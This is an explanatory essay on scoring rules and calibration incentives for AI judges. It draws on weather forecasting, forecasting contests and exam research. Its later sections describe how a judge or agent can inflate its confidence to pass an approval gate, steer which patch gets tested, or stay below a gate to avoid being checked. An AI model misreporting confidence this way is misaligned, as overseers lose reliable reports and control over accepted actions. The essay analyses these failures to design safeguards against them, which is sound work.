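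In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) apply log or Brier scores to the judge's probabilities, but use them to measure the arguing model's incentive to tell the truth. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when a model argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when a model argues for that, the model's log score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29 higher for telling the truth. They prefer this measure to the judge's accuracy because a judge that believes everything looks accurate when the models happen to be truthful. In a small test with 100 maths questions, debate gave the truth a larger advantage than the alternatives did.

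Other debate studies don't use probabilities. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) scores only whether the judge correctly marks an answer right or wrong. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. Because the judges didn't report their confidence, the study can't show whether they were less confident when they repeated those claims.

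## What have incentives done to human forecasters and test-takers?

Weather forecasters are unusually well calibrated. They predict the same kind of event every day and soon learn what happened. But people exaggerate when only the top scorer wins, and they often hedge when a large payment or their reputation depends on the forecast. AI judges face some of the same incentives but may not share people's dislike of risk.

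### Forecasters who see their scores

The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* calls the field unique because researchers have evaluated very large sets of its probability forecasts in detail. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from US programmes that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities.

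Most people can't give well-calibrated probabilities, at least without practice. In *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the experiments and found overconfidence in most tasks. When people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, the value fell outside them 20% to 50% of the time.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program* (Sangster and Manker, 1986) describes the Weather Service's usual tables, which list how often it rained after each stated probability, along with Brier scores. A forecaster who sees that it rained on half of their 30% days can adjust. But Lichtenstein and colleagues found little research on how well training improves calibration, so the forecasters' years of daily practice are only a plausible explanation.

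A developer can give an AI judge far more feedback than any human forecaster gets, but it is harder to find labels as reliable as the rain gauge readings used to check rain forecasts.

Even forecasters with good feedback have motives besides accuracy. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes a questionnaire that 689 Weather Service forecasters answered in 1972. About half were affected by their impressions of how the public interpreted their forecasts. In response, some overclaimed by moving their forecasts towards a definite yes or no, and others hedged by moving theirs towards the usual frequency of rain.

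### Rain forecasts for a commercial audience

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 forecasts by The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, with rainfall at 42 locations over 14 months. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low ones greatly overstated the chance of rain. The Weather Channel gave a same-day chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on only 5.5% of them. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance exceeds 10% would have carried one each time and rarely needed it.

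Bickel and Kim trace the bias to the forecasting procedure rather than to the audience, though people probably do resent unexpected rain more than an umbrella they didn't need. The human forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The program counted any probability up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent.

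The forecasts that people rarely edited were worse. Eight days ahead, the computer system gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. These forecasts had a Brier score 12% worse than always forecasting the average frequency of rain would have scored.

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) later compared the broadcaster with the Weather Service, using 12.8 million forecasts from three providers. The table shows next-day forecasts. The skill score is the proportion by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on always reporting the average frequency.

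| Forecaster and season | Average forecast | Frequency of rain | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Service, October–March | 20.1% | 21.8% | 0.469 |
| Weather Channel, October–March | 24.8% | 21.6% | 0.420 |
| Weather Service, April–September | 18.9% | 22.0% | 0.358 |
| Weather Channel, April–September | 22.5% | 21.8% | 0.330 |

The Weather Service had more skill, but its forecasts were too low on average, and most of its warm-season probabilities failed the calibration test. This may be partly because it never showed 0% and usually left out 10%, and the researchers counted each blank as 0%. The test was also very strict. A forecaster who gave 20,000 forecasts of 30% would fail if it rained on 31% of those days.

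In an earlier and smaller comparison, *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) collected about a year of Oklahoma City forecasts from the Weather Service and the main local media, and concluded that there was no clear answer to which forecasts were best.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of a commercial audience, because the providers also used different tools and procedures. The editing program offers a more useful lesson for AI judges. If all of a judge's low probabilities are too high, the developer should check how the software converts its replies into numbers before changing the reward.

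### Why paying only the winner rewards exaggeration

Most forecasting competitions rank people by a proper score and give prizes to those at the top. A forecaster who wants to win cares about beating the others, not about the score itself.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters compete for the better score. The first thinks an event has a probability of 0.8, and the second thinks 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

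Anna may not know what Ben will report. Let p be her belief, r her report and F(r) the probability that Ben's report is below hers. If the event happens, the higher report wins, and if it doesn't, the lower one wins. Provided Ben's report gives her no further information about the event, her chance of winning is

pF(r) + (1 − p)(1 − F(r)) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)F(r).

The factor 2p − 1 also appeared in the linear reward, and it has the same effect here. If p is above 0.5, Anna does best by reporting a number high enough to exceed anything Ben might say. If p is below 0.5, she should report the lowest number she can. This holds because the Brier, log and spherical scores all rank the higher report first if the event happens.

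Even a small prize for beating a rival can give a forecaster reason to exaggerate. Suppose Anna thinks an event is 80% likely and knows that Ben will report 0.9. She receives a Brier-based score from 0 to 1, plus a bonus if she beats him. Reporting just above 0.9 instead of 0.8 lowers her expected score by about 0.01 but raises her chance of the bonus from 20% to 80%. She therefore gains on average from exaggerating if the bonus is above about 0.017.

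In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model forecasters with this mixture of motives. They find that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, and they show how a decision maker who knows this can revise the reports.

Contestants do tailor their entries to beat their rivals. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, runs one each year on US college basketball. Witkowski and colleagues quote the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which isn't necessarily the most accurate one.

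Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the person using the forecasts. Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in 2013 that a simple average of exaggerated forecasts can be more accurate than an average of honest ones, in a model where forecasters share some information and each have some of their own. Honest forecasts all use the shared information, so their average gives it too much weight. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

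### A lottery that restores honesty

No contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy. Once the other reports are in, each report a forecaster could make determines the list of outcomes in which she wins. There are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many such lists, so some different reports must share a list and give her the same chance of winning. If one of those reports is her honest belief, she does just as well by submitting another.

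Witkowski and colleagues solve this by drawing the winner at random, with better odds for better scores. If there are n forecasters, each with a score between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − average score of the others).

The chances add up to 1. Anna can't affect Ben's score, so she gets the best odds by maximising her own expected score. Under a proper rule, she does that by reporting her true belief. The idea builds on a payment rule in Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, which pays each forecaster according to the difference between their score and the others' average score.

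The table gives Anna's chance of winning, by her own estimate, if Ben reports 0.9 and the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty.

| Anna's report | Best score wins | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 49.4% |

A more obvious lottery, in which each forecaster's chance of winning is their share of the total score, would not work. The total differs between outcomes, so a point adds more to a forecaster's chance of winning when everyone does badly. Forecasters would then shift their reports towards the less likely outcome.

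The lottery also works for people who dislike risk, because there is only one prize and anyone who wants it prefers a better chance of getting it.

However, the lottery is bad at picking the best forecaster. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery on each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. This version gives forecasters an incentive to report honestly only if learning about one event wouldn't change their beliefs about the others.

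This method can require a very large number of events. Suppose every event is like the one above and Anna's 0.8 is correct. She wins each lottery 50.5% of the time, so she needs about 27,000 events to have a 95% chance of winning the most lotteries. If both forecasters reported honestly anyway, adding up their scores would give her the same chance of coming first with about 170 events.

### Choosing the best of many judges

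Picking the best-scoring of many AI judges resembles a contest, even if no judge is trying to win. Suppose a developer has 20 judges, each right 70% of the time. Ten report a confidence of 0.7 and ten report 0.9. The developer tests each on 20 cases and keeps the one with the best Brier score.

If the judges make their errors independently, the winner will be one of the overclaiming judges about 66% of the time, counting half of the ties. With only one judge of each kind, the figure is 34%. Luck moves an overclaiming judge's score twice as far in either direction, so with many candidates the top score often belongs to an overclaiming judge that happened to be right more often than usual. (These figures come from the binomial distribution, not from an experiment.)

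The honest lottery would be a poor remedy here because it protects against contestants who adapt their reports to the prize, and these judges don't. The developer can use more test cases instead. With 1,000 cases per judge, an overclaiming judge would almost never come first. But the original incentive returns if companies submit their judges to a public leaderboard, because the companies can tune their judges to finish first.

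The choice of scoring rule can also decide which forecaster wins. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.7, one forecaster reports 0.9 and another reports 0.51. On average, the forecast of 0.51 gets the better Brier score, while the forecast of 0.9 gets the better spherical score. A developer comparing AI judges should therefore use a scoring rule that reflects the errors users care about.

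Dividing rewards by their spread within a group can make training favour whichever report was closer to the outcome, as in Anna and Ben's contest.

### Protecting a reputation

Forecasters who aren't competing for a prize may still want to look well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled this in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), where clients judge a forecaster's talent by comparing the forecast with the outcome.

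Suppose everyone expects economic growth of 2%, and a forecaster's private research points to 4%. If the two figures deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 3%. Clients who trust the forecaster will infer from a forecast of 3% that the research pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, and would look more talented if clients thought the research had pointed to 3%. The forecaster therefore hedges towards the common view and forecasts 2.5%, from which clients will infer that the research pointed to 3%.

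Clients who understand this incentive will stop taking forecasts at face value. In the resulting equilibrium, forecasts are no longer biased towards the consensus, but they are less precise because clients can't trust fine distinctions. Ottaviani and Sørensen also model a winner-take-all contest, in which forecasters instead exaggerate their differences from the consensus. So the same person could have a reason to stay near the consensus in one job and move away from it in another.

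Although an AI judge has no career to protect, a developer could create a similar incentive by rewarding it for seeming competent, for example by having a second model rate how well informed its report looks. Scoring the report against the label with a proper scoring rule avoids this, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the judge.

### Hedging for money

Under a proper score, someone who cares only about the average payment does best by reporting honestly. Most people also care about risk, and in *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) studied how this affects their reports. They worked out how risk-averse people would report under every proper rule, then tested these predictions in an experiment. They varied the size of the payments, gave some participants a financial stake in the event, and let others hedge with an additional bet. Larger payments moved reports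 towards 50%, so paying more for accuracy can make a report less honest.

A stake in the outcome adds another reason to misreport. The earlier expert, whose satisfaction grows with the square root of their payment, would report about 0.65 for an event they believe has a probability of 0.7. If the expert receives an extra payment of 1 when the event happens, their best report falls to about 0.58. The lower report works like insurance because it pays more if the event doesn't happen, which is when the expert would otherwise have least.

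Neither effect necessarily applies to a model trained to maximise average reward. Adding a fixed amount to the reward whenever B is better changes the average reward but not which report maximises it. If a judge hedges in training, the cause is therefore more likely to be something else, such as noisy labels, a flaw in the reward or behaviour learned in earlier training.

Economists have tried to remove the effect of risk from human experiments by paying participants in chances of winning a fixed prize, as in the lottery contest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the best-known version in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told participants the actual probability of an event, so any other report was false. Explaining the incentives increased false reports, most of which were closer to 50% than the actual probability was. In a separate test, participants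 chose directly among the pairs of winning chances on offer, and most did not choose the pair that gave the best overall chance of winning.

An example suggests why people might favour the centre of the scale. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.2, and the chance of winning the prize is 1 minus the Brier penalty.

| Report | Chance of the prize if the event happens | If it doesn't | Overall |
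|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (honest) | 36% | 96% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 84% | 80% |

Hedging lowers the participant's overall chance by four points but raises the chance by 28 points if the unlikely event happens. Someone who looks at the two separate chances without weighting them by how likely each case is may find the second row fairer.

This finding may be relevant to a judge that reads a scoring rule in its prompt, because such a judge has to work out what the rule implies, as the participants did. A judge trained on the rule learns from the rewards instead. Stating the penalty helped the models that Kalai and colleagues tested, but those models faced the simpler choice between answering and abstaining. A developer could repeat the human experiment cheaply by giving a judge cases with known probabilities, with and without an explanation of the score.

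### What vague words lose

People also hedge by using words such as "likely" or "probably", which are hard to score. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common verbal scales, including the one recommended to US intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the result didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

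The loss depends on how coarse the scale is. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each word stands for the midpoint of one of several ranges of equal width, rounding adds one twelfth of the square of that width to the average Brier score.

| Number of grades | Added Brier penalty | Increase over honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.009 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 0.003 | 2.0% |
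| 7 | 0.002 | 1.0% |

The figures for weather forecasts are similar. Sangster and Manker reduced a computer system's rain probabilities from 12 levels to six. The 12-level version had a better Brier score than the six-level one, by 0.9% for the coming night, 0.4% for the next day and 1.6% for the night after that. Much of the improvement came from cases where the six-level version gave 10% and the 12-level version gave 20%.

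These losses look small, but they assume that everyone reads a word as the same number. If one user takes "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%, the loss is larger. The same applies to AI judges, because the loss depends on the information in a report, not the motives behind it. A judge limited to five grades would lose little accuracy if the developer attached a probability to each. A judge that can only answer A or B would lose much more.

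### Exams that penalise wrong answers

Exams have long used penalties to discourage guessing. On a question with five options, a common rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one and gives 0 for a blank. A random guess scores zero on average, but a student who can rule out just one option gains an average of 0.0625 points by guessing among the other four. Someone who wants the highest average score therefore almost never has a reason to leave a question blank.

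Many students leave questions blank when wrong answers are penalized. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Katherine Baldiga gave people practice questions from a US college admissions test. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question. When there was a small penalty and the instructions presented the task as the real test, women skipped more questions than men. The two groups showed no difference in knowledge or confidence, and attitudes to risk explained only part of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions got lower scores.

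Coffman and Klinowski found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores* (2020). When Chile's national university entrance exam penalised wrong answers, women skipped many more questions than men. Removing the penalty reduced that gap and narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high-performing students.

A penalised score therefore measures willingness to guess as well as knowledge. The same applies to AI judges, although their reasons for abstaining will differ and can include earlier training or the wording of the prompt. If one judge scores lower than another because it abstains more, forcing it to give verdicts can show whether it lacks knowledge or only needs a different threshold for abstaining.

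## What if the judge's report changes what happens next?

A strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the report affects nothing except its own score. In practice, a judge's report often determines whether a program accepts the verdict or whether anyone checks it, and the judge can then earn more with a false report than with a true one. Most of the known remedies are easy to apply to AI judges, but almost nobody has tried them in training.

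### A bonus for being accepted

Suppose a program accepts every verdict for which the judge reports a confidence of at least 0.9 and sends the rest to a person. The judge's reward is the negative of its Brier penalty, plus a small bonus b if the program accepts the verdict.

If the judge believes that its verdict has a 0.88 chance of being correct, an honest report has an expected reward of −0.1056. A report of 0.9 adds (0.9 − 0.88)² = 0.0004 to the expected penalty but earns the bonus b. Lying therefore gives the judge a higher expected reward whenever b exceeds 0.0004. Using the joint reward doesn't help, because misreporting lowers its expected value by the same amount.

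More generally, the judge inflates its report whenever its belief falls less than √b short of the gate (the confidence at which the program starts accepting). The table shows the effect on a judge whose beliefs are accurate and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

| Bonus for acceptance | Lowest belief reported as 0.9 or more | Verdicts accepted | Accuracy of accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 20% | 95% |
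| 0.0004 | 0.88 | 24% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.04 | 0.70 | 60% | 85% |
| 0.16 | 0.50 | 100% | 75% |

A bonus of 0.01 for each accepted verdict doubles the error rate among those verdicts, from 5% to 10%. A developer could easily create such a bonus by accident, for example by deducting a little from the judge's score for each case that goes to a person.

The bonus does this damage because it is the same for right and wrong verdicts. If an accepted verdict instead gains b when it is right and loses 9b when it is wrong, the judge with a belief of 0.88 expects to lose 0.2b by getting through the gate. This is Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9. Adding it to the Brier score leaves the total strictly proper, so the judge has no reason to lie. (This follows from the formulas, and it requires someone to find out later whether accepted verdicts were right.)

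### The behavioral credibility trilemma

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies the same conflict in AI agents that state their confidence before acting. The agent's reward combines a strictly proper score with a bonus for each action that passes the gate. The agent knows its chance of success, but the overseer doesn't. On some tasks, even the most valuable action has a chance of success below the gate's threshold.

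The paper proves that no agent can then do three things at once: always choose the most valuable action, always report its true chance of success, and always get approval. On a hard task, the most valuable action's chance of success is below the gate's threshold, so an agent that reports it honestly is refused approval.

Put like this, the theorem almost restates its assumptions, since a gate that lets everything through would be useless. Any two of the three are possible together. An agent can be honest and ask permission, or exaggerate and act alone. It can also be honest and act alone if it switches to a safer, less valuable action. A judge comparing two answers doesn't have that last option, because it has no easier verdict to switch to.

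The theorem also requires calibration in a strict sense, where every report equals the true chance for that case. Under the ordinary definition, the base-rate trick gets around the theorem, because a judge that is right 92% of the time overall can report 0.92 on every case and always clear a gate of 0.9. Lovén and colleagues point out that such reports defeat the purpose of the gate.

With a sharp gate, the agent exaggerates when the bonus exceeds the squared distance to the gate, as in the example above. With a gradual gate, the agent always gains by exaggerating somewhat. If the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at a report of 0.8 to 1 at a report of 1, and the bonus is 0.01, an agent with a belief of 0.88 will report 0.905.

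Small lies also take many checks to detect, because halving the exaggeration quadruples the number needed. A developer would need to check about 2,600 verdicts to tell 88% accuracy from 90% with a 5% chance of error either way.

A developer who knows the bonus can allow for it by raising the gate. If the bonus is 0.0025 and the developer wants only beliefs of 0.9 or more to get through, the gate should be at 0.95. Judges with beliefs between 0.9 and 0.95 will then report 0.95, while those with lower beliefs would lose more score by lying than the bonus adds. The developer accepts only the intended verdicts, although some of the reported numbers are false. But once the bonus is above 0.01, even a gate at 1 lets through some beliefs below 0.9.

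It is less certain that training would produce these lies. With a sharp gate, honesty remains a local optimum, because a judge with a belief of 0.8 gains nothing by reporting 0.81. Training that changes reports only slightly might never reach 0.9, where the judge would gain. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under the Brier score, training pushes reports upwards from honesty if they vary around an adjustable average with symmetric, bell-shaped noise. They also give examples with other kinds of noise where it doesn't. A judge that tends to write a few round numbers may not meet the conditions of the proof.

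Their experiment doesn't settle this, because it didn't train a model. It sampled up to 32 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 100 maths, factual and coding tasks, and selected the answer with the best combination of Brier score and bonus. With the largest bonus, the Brier score of the selected answers was 41% worse than with no bonus. On hard tasks with a gate of 0.7, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. This was expected, because the selection formula rewarded answers that cleared the gate. Two other small models showed the same pattern. The confidence was calculated from the probabilities of the words in the answer, because the model's written confidence was 1.0 in 93% of selected answers and 0.95 in the rest.

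The paper proposes two solutions. In the first, the agent passes hard tasks to a competent delegate and something forces it to report honestly, which assumes that much of the problem is already solved. In the second, a separate critic with no stake in approval reports the confidence. This suits AI judges well because a judge is already separate from the model whose answer it assesses. The developer only has to make sure the judge's reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is accepted. However, the critic must know as much about the chance of success as the agent does, and its errors let some bad cases through.

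### When a forecast decides which option gets tried

A judge can also choose what it is scored on by influencing decisions with its forecasts. Suppose it forecasts whether each of two software patches will pass a slow set of tests. The developer runs only the patch with the higher forecast, so only that forecast is scored. The judge believes that patch A has a 60% chance of passing and patch B a 5% chance. If it reports this, the developer runs A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it reports 0% for A and 5% for B, the developer runs B and the expected penalty is only 0.0475. The judge lowers its expected penalty by steering the developer to a patch that will almost certainly fail, because that failure is easy to predict.

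Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem affects every rule that picks an action from the forecasts without randomness. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, illustrate it with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance, and earns money by improving the forecast for whichever option the company chooses. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because that forecast needed no improvement. If the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

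The standard repair is to give every option some chance of being chosen and divide each score by that chance. If the developer runs the favoured patch 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the honest judge's expected penalty is

0.9 × 0.24/0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0475/0.1 = 0.2875.

The chances cancel, so the judge faces the sum of both Brier penalties whichever patch it steers the developer towards. The penalty for the lie is now 0.6475. Chen and colleagues prove that in a market with several forecasters, honesty is strictly best only if every option has some chance of being chosen. With a single forecaster, there are rare exceptions.

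The drawback is that the developer must sometimes choose the option with the worse forecast. In this example, that lowers the chance that the chosen patch passes from 60% to 54.5%. Giving the worse patch only a 1% chance of being chosen reduces the loss to about half a percentage point, but the rare scores for that patch are then multiplied by 100, which makes training very noisy. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used scores of this type in simulations to train agents on repeated choices. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests instead scoring forecasts of a proxy that the developer can observe whichever option is chosen, so the decision needs no randomness.

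Another solution is to ask the judge only for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that a single expert will recommend the best option if a better option gives the expert a higher expected score. The joint reward of Damani and colleagues meets this condition, because an honest judge's expected reward is the square of the probability that its recommendation succeeds. A judge that recommends patch A with a confidence of 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.0025 for patch B. The developer gets the best patch and an honest probability for it, but no reliable forecast for the other patch.

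### When a forecast changes the outcome

If the labeller reads the judge's report before labelling, the report can also affect the label used to score it. Suppose each extra 10 points of reported confidence that B is better raises the chance of a B label by 5 percentage points, and a report of 0.7 leads to a B label 70% of the time. An honest report of 0.7 then has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. A report of 1 raises the chance of a B label to 85% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.15, so the judge does best by claiming certainty.

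*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines an honest report as one that is accurate once its own effects have occurred. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers react to the forecast. If the AI forecast 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run would then match the forecast, so all three reports would be honest. But by the paper's formula, the AI gets its best Brier score by forecasting 100%, after which the chance of a run is 94.6%, so the scoring rule rewards the AI for helping to cause a run.

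For every strictly proper rule, there are provably cases where the best-scoring report is dishonest, even if only one honest report exists and the forecast's influence on the outcome is modest. If that influence varies in a smooth, random way, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest.

With two possible outcomes, a specially designed rule can keep the error as small as the developer likes, but it penalizes the same small misreport much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. If the influence is as strong as in the labelling example and the tolerated error is 0.01, the paper's rule penalizes a small misreport near 2/3 about 360 times as heavily as one near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

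Training the judge works better on outcomes that its current report can't affect. In the labelling example, the judge might start by reporting 0.9. People label B as better 80% of the time, so the judge learns to report 0.8. New labels then favour B 75% of the time, and the reports eventually settle at 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several training methods of this kind lead to honest reports under suitable conditions. An even simpler precaution for AI judges is to hide the judge's report from labellers until they have decided.

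### Verdicts that nobody checks

Many systems check only the verdicts they accept, perhaps because a wrong one eventually causes a complaint. If unchecked reports earn 0, a judge can choose whether to be scored, and whether it overstates or understates its confidence depends on the reward.

Under the Brier penalty alone, a judge with a belief of 0.95 expects to lose 0.0475 if it reports honestly and clears the gate of 0.9. It loses nothing if it reports 0.89, so it does better by staying below the gate even when it is almost certain. Under the joint reward, an accepted report of 0.9 has a positive expected reward for any belief above 0.45. A pairwise judge's belief in the answer it prefers is always at least 0.5, so it should report at least 0.9 on every comparison. Under both rewards, the developer has no labels for reports below the gate and can't tell whether they are honest.

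Checking a random share of the other cases solves this. Chen and colleagues compare their solution to grading by a teaching assistant who has time for only one question per exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and its mark counts in inverse proportion to that chance, students have no reason to neglect any. A developer could check a random 5% of the cases below the gate and multiply their scores by 20. A judge with a belief of 0.7 would then get an expected joint reward of 0.05 × 20 × 0.49 = 0.49 for reporting honestly, which is more than the 0.45 for claiming 0.9.

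The same method can be used to score ties and abstentions, although no published experiment seems to have tried it on judges. A checked tie can be scored as right if raters also call the answers equal, and wrong if they don't. With each abstention, the judge can record a probability that is hidden from the user and scored only if the case is checked. Even if abstaining earns a fixed reward, the developer can force verdicts on the sampled cases to check whether the judge was withholding information.

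This takes much less work than the repair for decisions, where the developer has to run the worse patch to learn what would have happened. An unaccepted verdict only needs a label. The judge must not be able to guess which cases will be checked. The weights also need care in group-relative training, because dividing by the spread of rewards cancels the factor of 20. A developer can avoid weights by picking the cases to check before seeing any reports and training only on those, but this means ignoring the other labels.

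### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer can try a stronger judge on uncertain cases before resorting to a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses three judges in order, starting with the cheap Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 (all since superseded). The system accepts a judge's verdict if its confidence is above the threshold set for that judge. Otherwise the case moves to the next judge, and if the last judge isn't confident enough either, the system abstains.

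One way to measure confidence is to show the judge a few examples of one annotator's preferences and ask for a verdict, then repeat this for up to five annotators and average the probabilities. On one set of chat comparisons, this lowered GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10.

The method sets its thresholds using about 500 comparisons that people have labelled. It starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step, each time calculating how high the true rate of disagreement with people could plausibly be. It stops before this upper limit passes the target. For example, if the target is 10% and 100 accepted cases include five disagreements, the threshold is acceptable because the 90% upper limit is about 9%. With six disagreements, the limit would exceed 10%.

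The margin for bad luck matters a lot. The table compares methods on summaries over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a target of 90% agreement.

| Method | Cases given a verdict | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, accept if its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted without a margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, threshold with a margin | 55.7% | 90.8% |

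With a target of 80%, a version of the system gave verdicts on 78% of chat comparisons at about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. GPT-4 alone usually missed that target. The system abstained more where people disagreed. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority on the cases it declined, compared with 90% on the cases it judged.

The guarantee covers only average agreement over the accepted cases, not any single verdict or particular subject. Agreement is measured against the majority of human raters, including any mistakes they share. There is also a one-in-ten chance that an unlucky set of labelled cases produces thresholds that miss the target. As with the SCOPE filter, new cases must resemble the labelled ones. Errors must also become rarer, or nearly so, as confidence rises. The system still met its targets more than 90% of the time when the labelled and new cases came from different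 chat models. That is reassuring, although switching chat models is a fairly mild change.

The thresholds are also valid only for judges that don't change. None of the three judges was rewarded for having its verdict accepted. If a developer later trained the cheapest one with a reward for avoiding escalation, its confidence would drift above its threshold and the old labelled cases would no longer reflect its behaviour. The developer would have to reset the thresholds with fresh labels after each round of training. Calibration can fail in a similar way when a model trains against the judge.
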